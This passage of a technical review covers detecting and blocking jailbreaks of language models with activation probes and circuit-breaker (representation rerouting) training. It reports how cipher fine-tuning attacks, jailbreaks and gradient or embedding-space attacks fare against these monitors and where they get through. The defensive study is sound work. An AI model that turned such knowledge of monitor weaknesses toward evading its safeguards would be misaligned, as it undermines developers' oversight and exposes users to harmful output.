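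Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got better results with the same idea, which they called prompted probing. They tested it on four tasks: finding harassment, finding violence, spotting false answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They added a yes-or-no question after each passage and trained a probe on the last token. This probe beat one trained without the question, by the widest margin when labelled examples were scarce. Putting the question before the passage as well helped only slightly more. Asking only at the end is more practical, because the model can process the passage once and then answer questions about several categories of harm.

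The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different baselines. Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probing with an unprompted probe that used only the last token, while the moving-average probe in the other study used every token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information spread over earlier tokens. If so, combining token scores well would provide some of the same benefit.

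They also tried gathering it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Their dictionary had roughly half a million features, with an average of 64 active at each token. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic classifier to those. On harassment, ten features were enough to do nearly as well when there were plenty of examples.

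Taking the highest value over a passage helped with these features but not with raw activations. A single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is mostly noise. But a feature that responds to threats can be informative even if it is active at only one word.

When the probes had plenty of training data, autoencoder probes roughly matched prompted probes, and combining the two methods improved results little. But autoencoder probes transferred less well to new kinds of text. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, prompted probes still performed well, while autoencoder probes did worse than plain ones. Training the autoencoder also took a lot of data, 136 billion tokens of text followed by 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing for developers who can handle extra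 computation on every exchange, and autoencoder probes for those who can train the autoencoder but can't handle that extra computation.

None of the four tasks involved people trying to hide what they were doing. That is a serious gap for any method that questions the model, because the user's text comes before the question and could influence the answer.

### Retraining only the last layer

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can only use evidence of harm that the model already represents linearly. A full classifier can compute new features from the text, but it requires a second model. As a compromise, Cunningham and colleagues copied the protected model's last layer and trained only the copy to recognize harm.

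The copy receives the same activations as the original last layer. It uses the same appended question as the suffix probe, and the developer trains it to complete the sentence with "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still generates the answers, so the developer can retrain the copy at any time without affecting what users see.

Unlike a weighted sum, a whole layer can compare information from different tokens and respond to a combination of signals that would be harmless on their own. It also takes more compute, because the copy must process every token in the conversation and the appended question needs a pass through the model. A rough estimate put this at 4.25% of the protected model's compute. Retraining more layers, up to the last 16, brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the earlier layers had already extracted most of the useful information.

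### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that can interrupt an answer must score unfinished text, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. This mismatch causes a problem even if every label is correct.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 100 tokens of ordinary chemistry. Exchange A continues with 20 tokens of forbidden instructions, so its label is 1. Exchange B stays harmless, so its label is 0. At each of the first 100 tokens the model has seen identical text and computes identical activations. The probe must therefore give the same probability *p* in both exchanges. The combined loss at such a token is

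−log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = 0.5. Ordinary training thus pushes the probe to rate a harmless opening as 50% likely to be harmful. More generally, the probe learns to predict how conversations that start this way tend to end, when its job is to say whether anything harmful has appeared yet.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to smooth the scores with a sliding window of *M* = 16 tokens:

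*z̄*(*t*) = (1/*M*) × [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)]

The probe then learns on the same kind of averaged score that it will use in service, which removes the mismatch in the earlier moving-average probe. An isolated spike has little effect on the result. The second change was to stop treating all positions in the exchange equally. The loss for an exchange with label *y* became

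*L* = sum over *t* of *a*(*t*) × loss(*y*, σ(*z̄*(*t*)))

with the weights

*a*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/τ) / sum over all positions *s* of exp(*z̄*(*s*)/τ)

These weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which is set to 1, controls how much extra weight high-scoring positions get. A very large τ would make the weights nearly equal again, and a τ near zero would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

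Suppose the probe gives the shared opening −4 at all 100 positions and the forbidden part +4 at all 20, ignoring the few windows that straddle the boundary. With equal weights, exchange A has an average loss of 3.35, almost all of it from the opening, where the probe was right. With the new weights, each position in the opening counts about 3,000 (e^8) times less than one in the forbidden part. The loss falls to 0.025, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless.

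In exchange B, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If one position out of 120 rises to +4 while the others stay at −4, equal weights give a loss of only 0.05. The new weights put 96% of the total on that position, and the loss is about 3.9. This matches deployment, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Weighting positions by confidence in either direction wouldn't work, because the loss would again penalize the probe for confidently scoring exchange A's opening as harmless.

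The method still doesn't show the probe which part of a harmful exchange is harmful. If the probe gives a high score to an unusual phrase that appears only in the harmful training examples, the loss for those examples is low and training doesn't correct the mistake. Correcting it requires harmless examples that contain the same phrase, so the choice of harmless training material matters as much as the formula.

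Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. They also tried training on the highest score reached so far, which resembles how the system behaves in use. This did worse, and they note that such a loss trains the probe on only one position at a time, which can make training difficult.

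The probe also did best when it used all layers, letting through about 1.4% of the attacks. All these comparisons used a fixed set of attacks, not adaptive ones.

After training the probe, the team replaced the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number for each ongoing conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### What a probe costs to run

To illustrate the cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues imagined an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation number by its weight and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per number. With *L* layers and *d* numbers per layer, the total is 2*Ld*. They assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

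2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token. The estimate of roughly 8 billion operations per token for Gemma 3 4B is sound, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the text part of the model.

The figures for the larger model are wrong, however. Google's configuration file, which a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives Gemma 3 27B 62 layers and a width of 5,376. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists the same values. The assumed 46 layers match the older Gemma 2 27B, according to the list of models in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). The corrected calculation is

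2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations per token

The error hardly affects the argument. The probe needs about 1/12,000 of the computation that the small classifier needs, rather than 1/21,000. Over a 2,000-token conversation, it would need about 1.3 billion operations, a sixth of what the classifier needs for one token. The probe adds about 0.001% to the computation of the 27-billion-parameter model, so the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues assumed for their probes looks high.

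The calculation counts arithmetic only, and it applies only while the model is answering. Checking a stored conversation would require running the protected model on it again, which would remove the saving.

### A test on unfamiliar conversations

A probe is only useful if it works on material unlike its training examples. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with probes for high-stakes interactions, which are conversations where what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than misuse. It includes, for example, a patient who asks about a dangerous symptom and means no harm. The study is therefore evidence about how well probes generalize, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

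McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples that varied in subject, tone, length and language. In early versions, particular words revealed the label, so they removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They then tested the probes on six collections that looked quite different, including medical records, mental health posts, conversations involving software tools and hostile prompts in several languages. GPT-4o labelled these as well. According to their summary of the work, people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

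The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the six collections. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The probe's performance was close to that of separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used about a millionth of the computation. It reads a single layer of 8,192 numbers, which takes about 16,000 operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion. The reduction is larger than in the Gemma example mainly because the Gemma probe read every layer.

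An AUROC of 0.91 makes a probe look more useful for blocking misuse than it is, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of harmless users. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. Cunningham and colleagues had already avoided this problem by scoring their detectors only on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low end.

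Despite the risk of dilution, a mean probe was among the study's best three designs, along with two that give some tokens more weight than others. A probe on the last token alone was consistently poor. At OpenAI, however, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging did much worse than using the last token. The results probably differ because the information sits in different places. Whether a medical conversation is high-stakes often depends on details spread throughout it, which averaging preserves. A request for weapons instructions inside a long document is closer to the dilution example of 20 tokens in 2,000. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of harm the probe is for and how long the inputs will be before choosing how to combine scores.

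Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. A company can collect that many examples of ordinary traffic in an afternoon, but examples of new jailbreaks are harder to collect because the company has to find the first ones before it can train on them.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts by hand to look for weaknesses. Their probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". It also failed on prompts that described unethical acts in ethical-sounding language, such as "responsible money laundering". They had filtered the training data to stop the probe from relying on such words.

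## How much of the model's capability a probe captures

If the argument for probes holds, a detector built on the protected model will keep pace with attacks that get stronger as models do. Some attacks do get stronger this way. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B reasoned too poorly in cipher for cipher attacks to work. The gap between reasoning in cipher and in plain text was smaller in larger models.

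To match the model's ability to recognize harm, a detector needs access to the model's representations and the ability to use them. A linear probe reads these representations but can use only the evidence that a weighted sum picks up. An external classifier can do more computation, within the limits of its size, but it has to decode disguised requests without the model's representations. Finding the size of external classifier that performs as well as a probe is one way to measure how much of the model's capability the probe captures.

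### Comparing probes with classifiers of known size

Cunningham and colleagues made this comparison for requests about biological weapons in their 2025 study of representation re-use. They trained every detector on the same set of roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested it on about 6,500 harmful ones. About 4,000 of these were disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and some of the types of disguise were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people attacking Claude 3.5 models, and each had drawn an answer that a classifier judged harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench's dangerous-looking requests, so false alarms were more common than they would be on ordinary traffic.

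They scored each detector only at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

The external classifiers came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest was the same size as the protected model, and the other four needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as the protected model. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative.

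| Detector | Computing, as a share of the protected model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% classifier |

The retrained layer worked from the same protected model as the probes, yet it matched a classifier roughly three to twelve times the size of the classifiers that the best probes matched. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference, because linear probes did well in early experiments at layers right up to the last. The activations must therefore have held evidence of harm that a weighted sum couldn't use.

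On this test, a linear probe on a capable model recognized harm about as well as a separate model between a fiftieth and an eleventh of its size. That is a lot of detection for 0.1% of the computing, but the probe is still far worse than the model at understanding disguises. If the fraction stayed the same at every size, a probe on a model ten times larger would match a classifier ten times larger, so the probe would improve along with the model but always lag behind it. The study used only one size of protected model, so it doesn't show whether the fraction stays the same.

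The study also contains evidence that access to a large model helps with unfamiliar disguises. On prompts like those in training, the detectors with a few retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. The detectors' losses were similar to those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that detectors based on a larger model generalize better to prompts unlike the training data. A developer would want this advantage, since a small model can learn the disguises the developer already knows about.

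Two features of the design could have shifted the results. First, the small classifiers were trained on amounts of data proportional to their size. Cunningham and colleagues note that more data, or training a small model to imitate a large one, might improve these classifiers, which would make the probes look worse by comparison. Second, the probes may have been at a disadvantage because they read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, while the human attackers had jailbroken Claude 3.5 models. If the older model failed to decode some of the prompts, its activations would have contained less information for the probes to use than those of the model that answered.

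### Reading every layer

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later got much better results with a linear probe. Their all-layer probe, described earlier, used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges. The training data included none of these attackers' work. The team set every detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

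The probe let through fewer attacks than a classifier built on an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly matched one built on Haiku 4.5 itself. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the result can't be converted into a percentage to compare with the 2025 figures.

The newer probe read more layers than the 2025 one, but it also read the answer and used a newer model, so the improvement has several possible causes. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse on the same model and attacks, so part of the 2025 shortfall may have come from reading too few layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the newer probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training data, so more data wouldn't have helped it.

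*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) suggests why extra layers help. It describes probes fitted at every layer of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes did best in the early to middle layers when the harmless examples were easy to tell from the harmful ones, and in substantially later layers when the two closely resembled each other. This would make sense if surface cues are available early and the meaning of a request takes longer to compute.

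Even at one layer, a single linear probe can miss much of what the model represents about harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) computed one harm direction from the last token and another from the highest values across all tokens. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, and removing the last-token direction from the activations left the other essentially intact.

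The 1.4% attack success rate may overstate how well the probe works. Nobody had designed these attacks to get past the probe, whereas Anthropic's earlier red-teaming targeted external classifiers, so the comparison may favour the probe. An attack also counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it, so the rate may understate the share of harmful answers that the probe missed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may also be too low because a flag at any point counted as a successful defense, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

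The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a problem that could contribute to this. A probe may score each harmful request above a harmless one on the same subject, yet have no single threshold that separates all the harmful requests from all the harmless ones. Suppose that on one subject a harmful question scores 3 and a harmless one scores 2, while on another subject the harmful question scores 1 and the harmless one scores 0. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful questions also flags the harmless one that scored 2.

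### Requests in cipher

Ciphers test more directly whether a probe can detect harmful content that a text classifier can't decode. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and attackers can use this service to train a model to take and answer harmful requests in cipher. Youstra and colleagues made seven such models from Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different cipher. They also tried two more secure schemes but dropped them because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. This fits the premise that a model must be able to decode a request to answer it usefully.

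One linear probe was trained on layer 32 activations at the last token, taken from several fine-tuned copies of the model. Its training data included four of the ciphers. The table gives the share of harmful requests in the other three that each detector caught. Cipher C came from a family absent from the training data.

| Detector | Cipher A | Cipher B | Cipher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
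| Claude Sonnet, told to look for hidden messages | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge the input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

OpenAI's classifier, which judges only the text, caught almost nothing. The Claude monitor did well on most ciphers. In one cipher that the probe had trained on, however, the monitor caught only 45.8% of requests, while the probe caught all of them. On models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, the probe classified at least 99.6% of the test examples correctly.

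These results don't establish that the probe recognized harm, which weakens their support for the argument. Youstra and colleagues left harmless use of the cipher-trained models out of the test, so every request in cipher was harmful. A probe that had learned to recognize only ciphers, regardless of what the messages said, could have scored just as well. The missing control is to send harmless requests in cipher to the same models and count how many the probe flags.

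When Youstra and colleagues trained a probe only on plain text, it had limited ability to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers. If the model represented a harmful request the same way whether or not it was in cipher, this probe should have worked. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection. They take this as a sign that the model's representation of harm doesn't depend on the particular cipher. We would also expect this improvement if the probe had started to flag ciphers.

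They also report that the model represents harm along many directions. After training a probe, they removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. Roughly the first 100 probes separated the classes almost perfectly. The same pattern could appear if the probes were detecting another pervasive difference between the classes, such as whether the text is in cipher.

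The study tested whether the directions affected behavior by pushing the model's activations along them while the model handled a harmful request in plain text. The model complied after a strong push along the first direction, but also after a strong push the opposite way, which looks more like general disruption than control over a harm representation. The study didn't include adaptive attacks.

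### Fitting the same probe to models of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probes improve with model size. They fitted the same kinds of probe to 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Public test sets were of little use for this because probes scored almost perfectly on many of them with only 32 labelled examples, which left little room for improvement.

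They therefore built six large datasets from pairs of examples that differed only in the words that determined the label. The tasks included judging whether statements were true, whether requests were harmful, and whether requests inside jailbreaks were harmful. In the jailbreak task, they put a harmful request and its harmless counterpart inside the same jailbreak, using 261 jailbreaks in all, so the jailbreak gave no clue to the label. The cipher study lacked this control.

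Wu and Wei defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect detector. With a million labelled examples, the error of the all-layer probe followed a power law:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. On true and false statements, *A* was 0.15 and α was 0.22 for the seven models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, and each doubling of size multiplied it by about 0.86. Other families improved faster or slower on the same task. The last column below is calculated from the one before it.

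| Family | Sizes tested | Effect of doubling model size on error | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | about 6 times |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | × 0.79 | about 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | about 24 times |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | × 0.89 | about 60 times |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | × 0.93 | about 750 times |

The OLMo 3 figure is weak evidence for a power law, because a line fits any two points exactly. Because the differences between families are large, a developer also can't assume that another company's rate of improvement will apply to its own models. Within a family, however, the pattern was regular enough to be useful. When Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smaller models, they predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The all-layer probe followed a power law on all six tasks in Qwen2.5, including harmful requests and jailbreaks,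 although the rates differed by task.

Larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. With *D* examples, the error was approximately

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *B* was 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on true and false statements. With no examples the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As *D* grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches the floor set by the model's size. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.19 for the largest. This could matter a great deal when a company has collected only a few examples of a new jailbreak.

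*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, by contrast, reports that detection was roughly stable across Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible, since the AUROC values in that study were already close to the maximum. It also reports that a separate classifier with 9 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. The largest Qwen2.5 model's error of 0.056 corresponds to a similar AUROC of 0.944, so it doesn't show that a probe on that model would catch most cases at a usable threshold.

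A falling error also doesn't show that probes capture a constant share of what models can do, because the models may improve faster. In a small comparison, McKenzie and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and also asked each model directly whether a conversation was high-stakes. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.887 on the smaller model and 0.916 on the larger, while direct questioning scored 0.877 and 0.929. Another table in their paper gives 0.916 and 0.970 for direct questioning, on what the paper describes as the same six test sets. With either pair of figures, direct questioning improved more than the probe did.

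At a 1% false positive rate, the best language-model monitor also outperformed the best probe, catching 55% of high-stakes conversations compared with 43%. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and most of these conversations were not attempts at misuse. Still, the comparison fits the 2025 result that a linear probe uses only part of what the model represents.

Probe quality improves with model size, but no one has measured whether it keeps pace with attacks. Wu and Wei tested every model on the same examples, and their models had not gone through the chat and refusal training that a deployed model receives. A larger model can also decode disguised requests that a smaller one can't, and attackers will use those. To test whether probes keep pace, researchers would have to collect the jailbreaks that work on each model and measure how many of them that model's probe detects, with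 every probe set to the same low false positive rate.

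## How representation rerouting makes harmful outputs break down

A probe doesn't change the protected model's ability to write a harmful answer, so the protection depends on the probe detecting harm. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the ability itself by retraining open models so that the processing behind a harmful answer breaks down, whatever input triggered it. They called this circuit breaking and found that representation rerouting was its most effective version.

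"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that refusal training leaves the harmful processing intact. It teaches the model to begin with a refusal, and if a jailbreak gets past that point, nothing else stops the harmful output. Attackers can disguise a request in countless ways, but the instructions they want stay much the same. A defense that targets the harmful answer therefore needs examples of such answers, but not of attacks. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the model to resist a collection of known attacks and often fails on others.

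This reasoning assumes that a model's activations on harmful text are similar no matter how the attacker obtained the text. Chua and colleagues measured harm signals in answers, and their results fit this assumption for role-play and rewording, but less well for requests disguised as code.

### Two sets of training text

The method uses a circuit breaker set, which is text on which the model should break down, and a retain set, which is text on which it should behave as before. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded examples whose wording was too similar to HarmBench, the public collection of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

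Representation rerouting was applied to Mistral-7B, which had little refusal training, and to Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had a lot. Llama 3 needed two changes to the data.

The researchers added refusals to the retain set because training without them could damage the refusals the model already gives. When they left out the added refusals, attacks succeeded less often (0.6% on average across six attacks, versus 2.5% with them), but the model's general ability declined.

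The other change was to delete the request from some harmful examples and keep only the answer. Llama 3 would normally refuse a plain harmful request, so its activations on a request followed by a harmful answer may reflect a refusal that a successful jailbreak would have suppressed. Training on such text could make the breakdown depend on that refusal. Without the request, nothing prompts a refusal, so the model processes the harmful answer much as it would after a jailbreak. Adding these examples cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. When an example includes a request, the training also covers the request's tokens, so the breakdown can begin before the answer does.

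### What happens in a training step

Training starts with two identical copies of the protected model. One stays frozen to provide the original activations. The other gets an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and training changes only those weights. An adapter usually adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and thin matrices with 16 columns or rows would add only about 131,000.

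Each step then goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of harmful text and a batch of text to retain.
2. It runs both batches through both copies and records the activations at the chosen layers. The model writes nothing here. It only processes text that already exists.
3. On the harmful text, it measures how far the new activations still point in the original direction. On the retained text, it measures how far they have moved.
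4. It adjusts the adapter to reduce a weighted sum of the two measurements.

The measurement on harmful text is the rerouting loss:

*L*(reroute) = ReLU(cos(original, new))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the product *a*·*b* divided by the lengths of *a* and *b*, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The measurement on retained text is the retain loss, the plain distance between the two activations:

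*L*(retain) = ‖original − new‖

The total at step *t* of *T* is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × *L*(reroute) + α(*t*/2*T*) × *L*(retain)

so the two weights move from (α, 0) at the start to (α/2, α/2) at the end. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps. The weights therefore began near (10, 0), passed (7.5, 2.5) at step 75 and finished at (5, 5). This order makes sense because a fresh adapter normally changes nothing. At the start the retain loss is zero and the cosine is 1, so there is everything to reroute and nothing yet to repair. Protecting ordinary text matters more as the rerouting begins to disturb the model.

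The researchers put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and computed the losses at layers 10 and 20. The run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### The losses in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the frozen model computes (3, 4), which has length 5. If the new model computes (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The activation has barely turned, and the rerouting loss stays high. Other possibilities are:

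| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Doubling the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't lower the rerouting loss, because the loss depends only on direction. Turning the activation by a right angle to (4, −3) brings the loss to zero. Without the ReLU, the opposite vector (−3, −4) would have a loss of −1, so training would keep turning the activation past the right angle until it had reversed. A reversed activation still lies on the original line and carries the same information with its sign flipped. With the ReLU, the loss is zero from the right angle onward, so training stops turning the activation there.

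If (3, 4) came from retained text, the loss would be the value in the last column. The retain loss penalizes any change to the representation, even if only its length changes.

Each activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 dimensions are perpendicular to the original activation. The rerouting loss doesn't specify where in that space the new activation should go. The later layers learned to continue text from activations like the original, so they tend to produce nonsense, or sometimes a refusal, when they receive an unrelated one.

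The loss also applies to the whole activation, including the topic, the grammar and whatever else the model represents at that token. This makes rerouting much more destructive than removing one direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. A model that loses only its refusal direction still writes fluent, compliant text, while a rerouted model loses what it needs to continue the answer.

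Training builds a detector into the weights, along with the response it triggers, even though the algorithm contains no explicit detector. The same adapter handles all text, so it can make both losses small only by responding to some difference between the two data sets. A jailbreak that makes harmful activations look benign can therefore get past this detector, as it would get past a probe.

### The unlearning method it grew out of

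Rerouting adapts an earlier method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed to make a model forget a hazardous subject. Three of the researchers, including Zou, worked on both papers. RMU also compares a model in training with a frozen copy and penalizes changes on ordinary text, but it moves activations on hazardous text towards a fixed target:

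*L*(forget) = ‖new − *c* × *u*‖²

The vector *u* is a random unit vector, chosen once before training, and *c* sets the target's length. The hazardous text came from biology papers and software repositories, so RMU aimed at a body of knowledge, whereas rerouting aims at many kinds of harmful answers.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. On the open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model also got much worse at introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues altered only three layers, and they concede that RMU may therefore obscure knowledge more than erase it. Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting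 from Utility* (2026) reports an unlearning method that does better.

Zou and colleagues tried RMU's fixed random target in place of their cosine loss. On Llama 3, training failed to converge. On Mistral it worked, and attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average, against 7.0% with the cosine loss. But the model scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, against 7.5 with the cosine loss. They also tried drawing a new random target at every step. On Llama 3 this converged when all the target's numbers were positive, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, against 2.5% with the cosine loss.

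The trouble with fixed targets probably comes from their length. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B one layer at a time, with the target's length, *c*, set to 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and did poorly from layer 11 onward. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards the target during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length stayed the same. When Dang and colleagues set the target's length in proportion to the original activation's length, the method worked in most layers.

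Zou and colleagues computed their losses at layers 10 and 20, so they may have run into the same problem, although they used a different model. The cosine loss avoids this problem because it ignores the activations' length. It is also easier for the adapter to satisfy, because the adapter can turn each activation to any direction perpendicular to the original instead of moving all of them to one point.

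Dang and colleagues' analysis is also a reason to be careful with robustness results for this family of methods. Some attacks use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. If RMU sends every hazardous input to nearly the same activation, changing a word makes almost no difference, so the gradients don't help the attacker. An attack can then fail even though the knowledge is still in the weights. Li and colleagues tested a gradient attack on only two questions. It succeeded against the original model within 50 steps but still hadn't succeeded against the unlearned model after 2,500.

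### The results reported in June 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the rerouted models in ten settings. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. The table gives the attack success rate in five of these settings and the average over all ten.

| Setting | Mistral-7B | Rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
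| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attack using the model's gradients | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The drop in the embedding-space row was the most surprising result, since that attack gives the attacker so much freedom. But the averages make the method look better than it is in some ways. They include plain requests, and the original Mistral model complied with more than half of those, so ordinary refusal training would have achieved part of the improvement. The averages also make it harder to see that the method did worst against jailbreaks refined by another language model. Nearly a quarter of these still worked on rerouted Mistral, and the attack needs no access to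 the weights.

The comparison with adversarial training supports the claim that rerouting generalizes better. A version of Mistral trained against one gradient attack resisted that attack slightly better than the rerouted model, with a success rate for the attack of 7.8% compared with 11.2%. But its average attack success rate across all ten settings was 31.7%. It also scored much lower on MT-Bench, at 6.0 compared with 7.5, though the two models differed in their earlier fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

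The paper reports that general ability fell by less than 1%, which is correct for the averages. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's average stayed at 65.4 and Llama 3's fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Scores on individual tests changed more. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, Mistral lost 2.2 points and Llama 3 lost 1.8.

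The effect on harmless users was larger. Out of 500 ordinary WildChat requests, the original Llama 3 refused 11 (2.2%), and the rerouted version refused or garbled 31 (6.2%). Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Even allowing for different samples and ways of counting refusals, both rerouted models were far above the 0.1% that Anthropic's team later aimed for, so they probably refused or garbled far too many requests for a commercial service.

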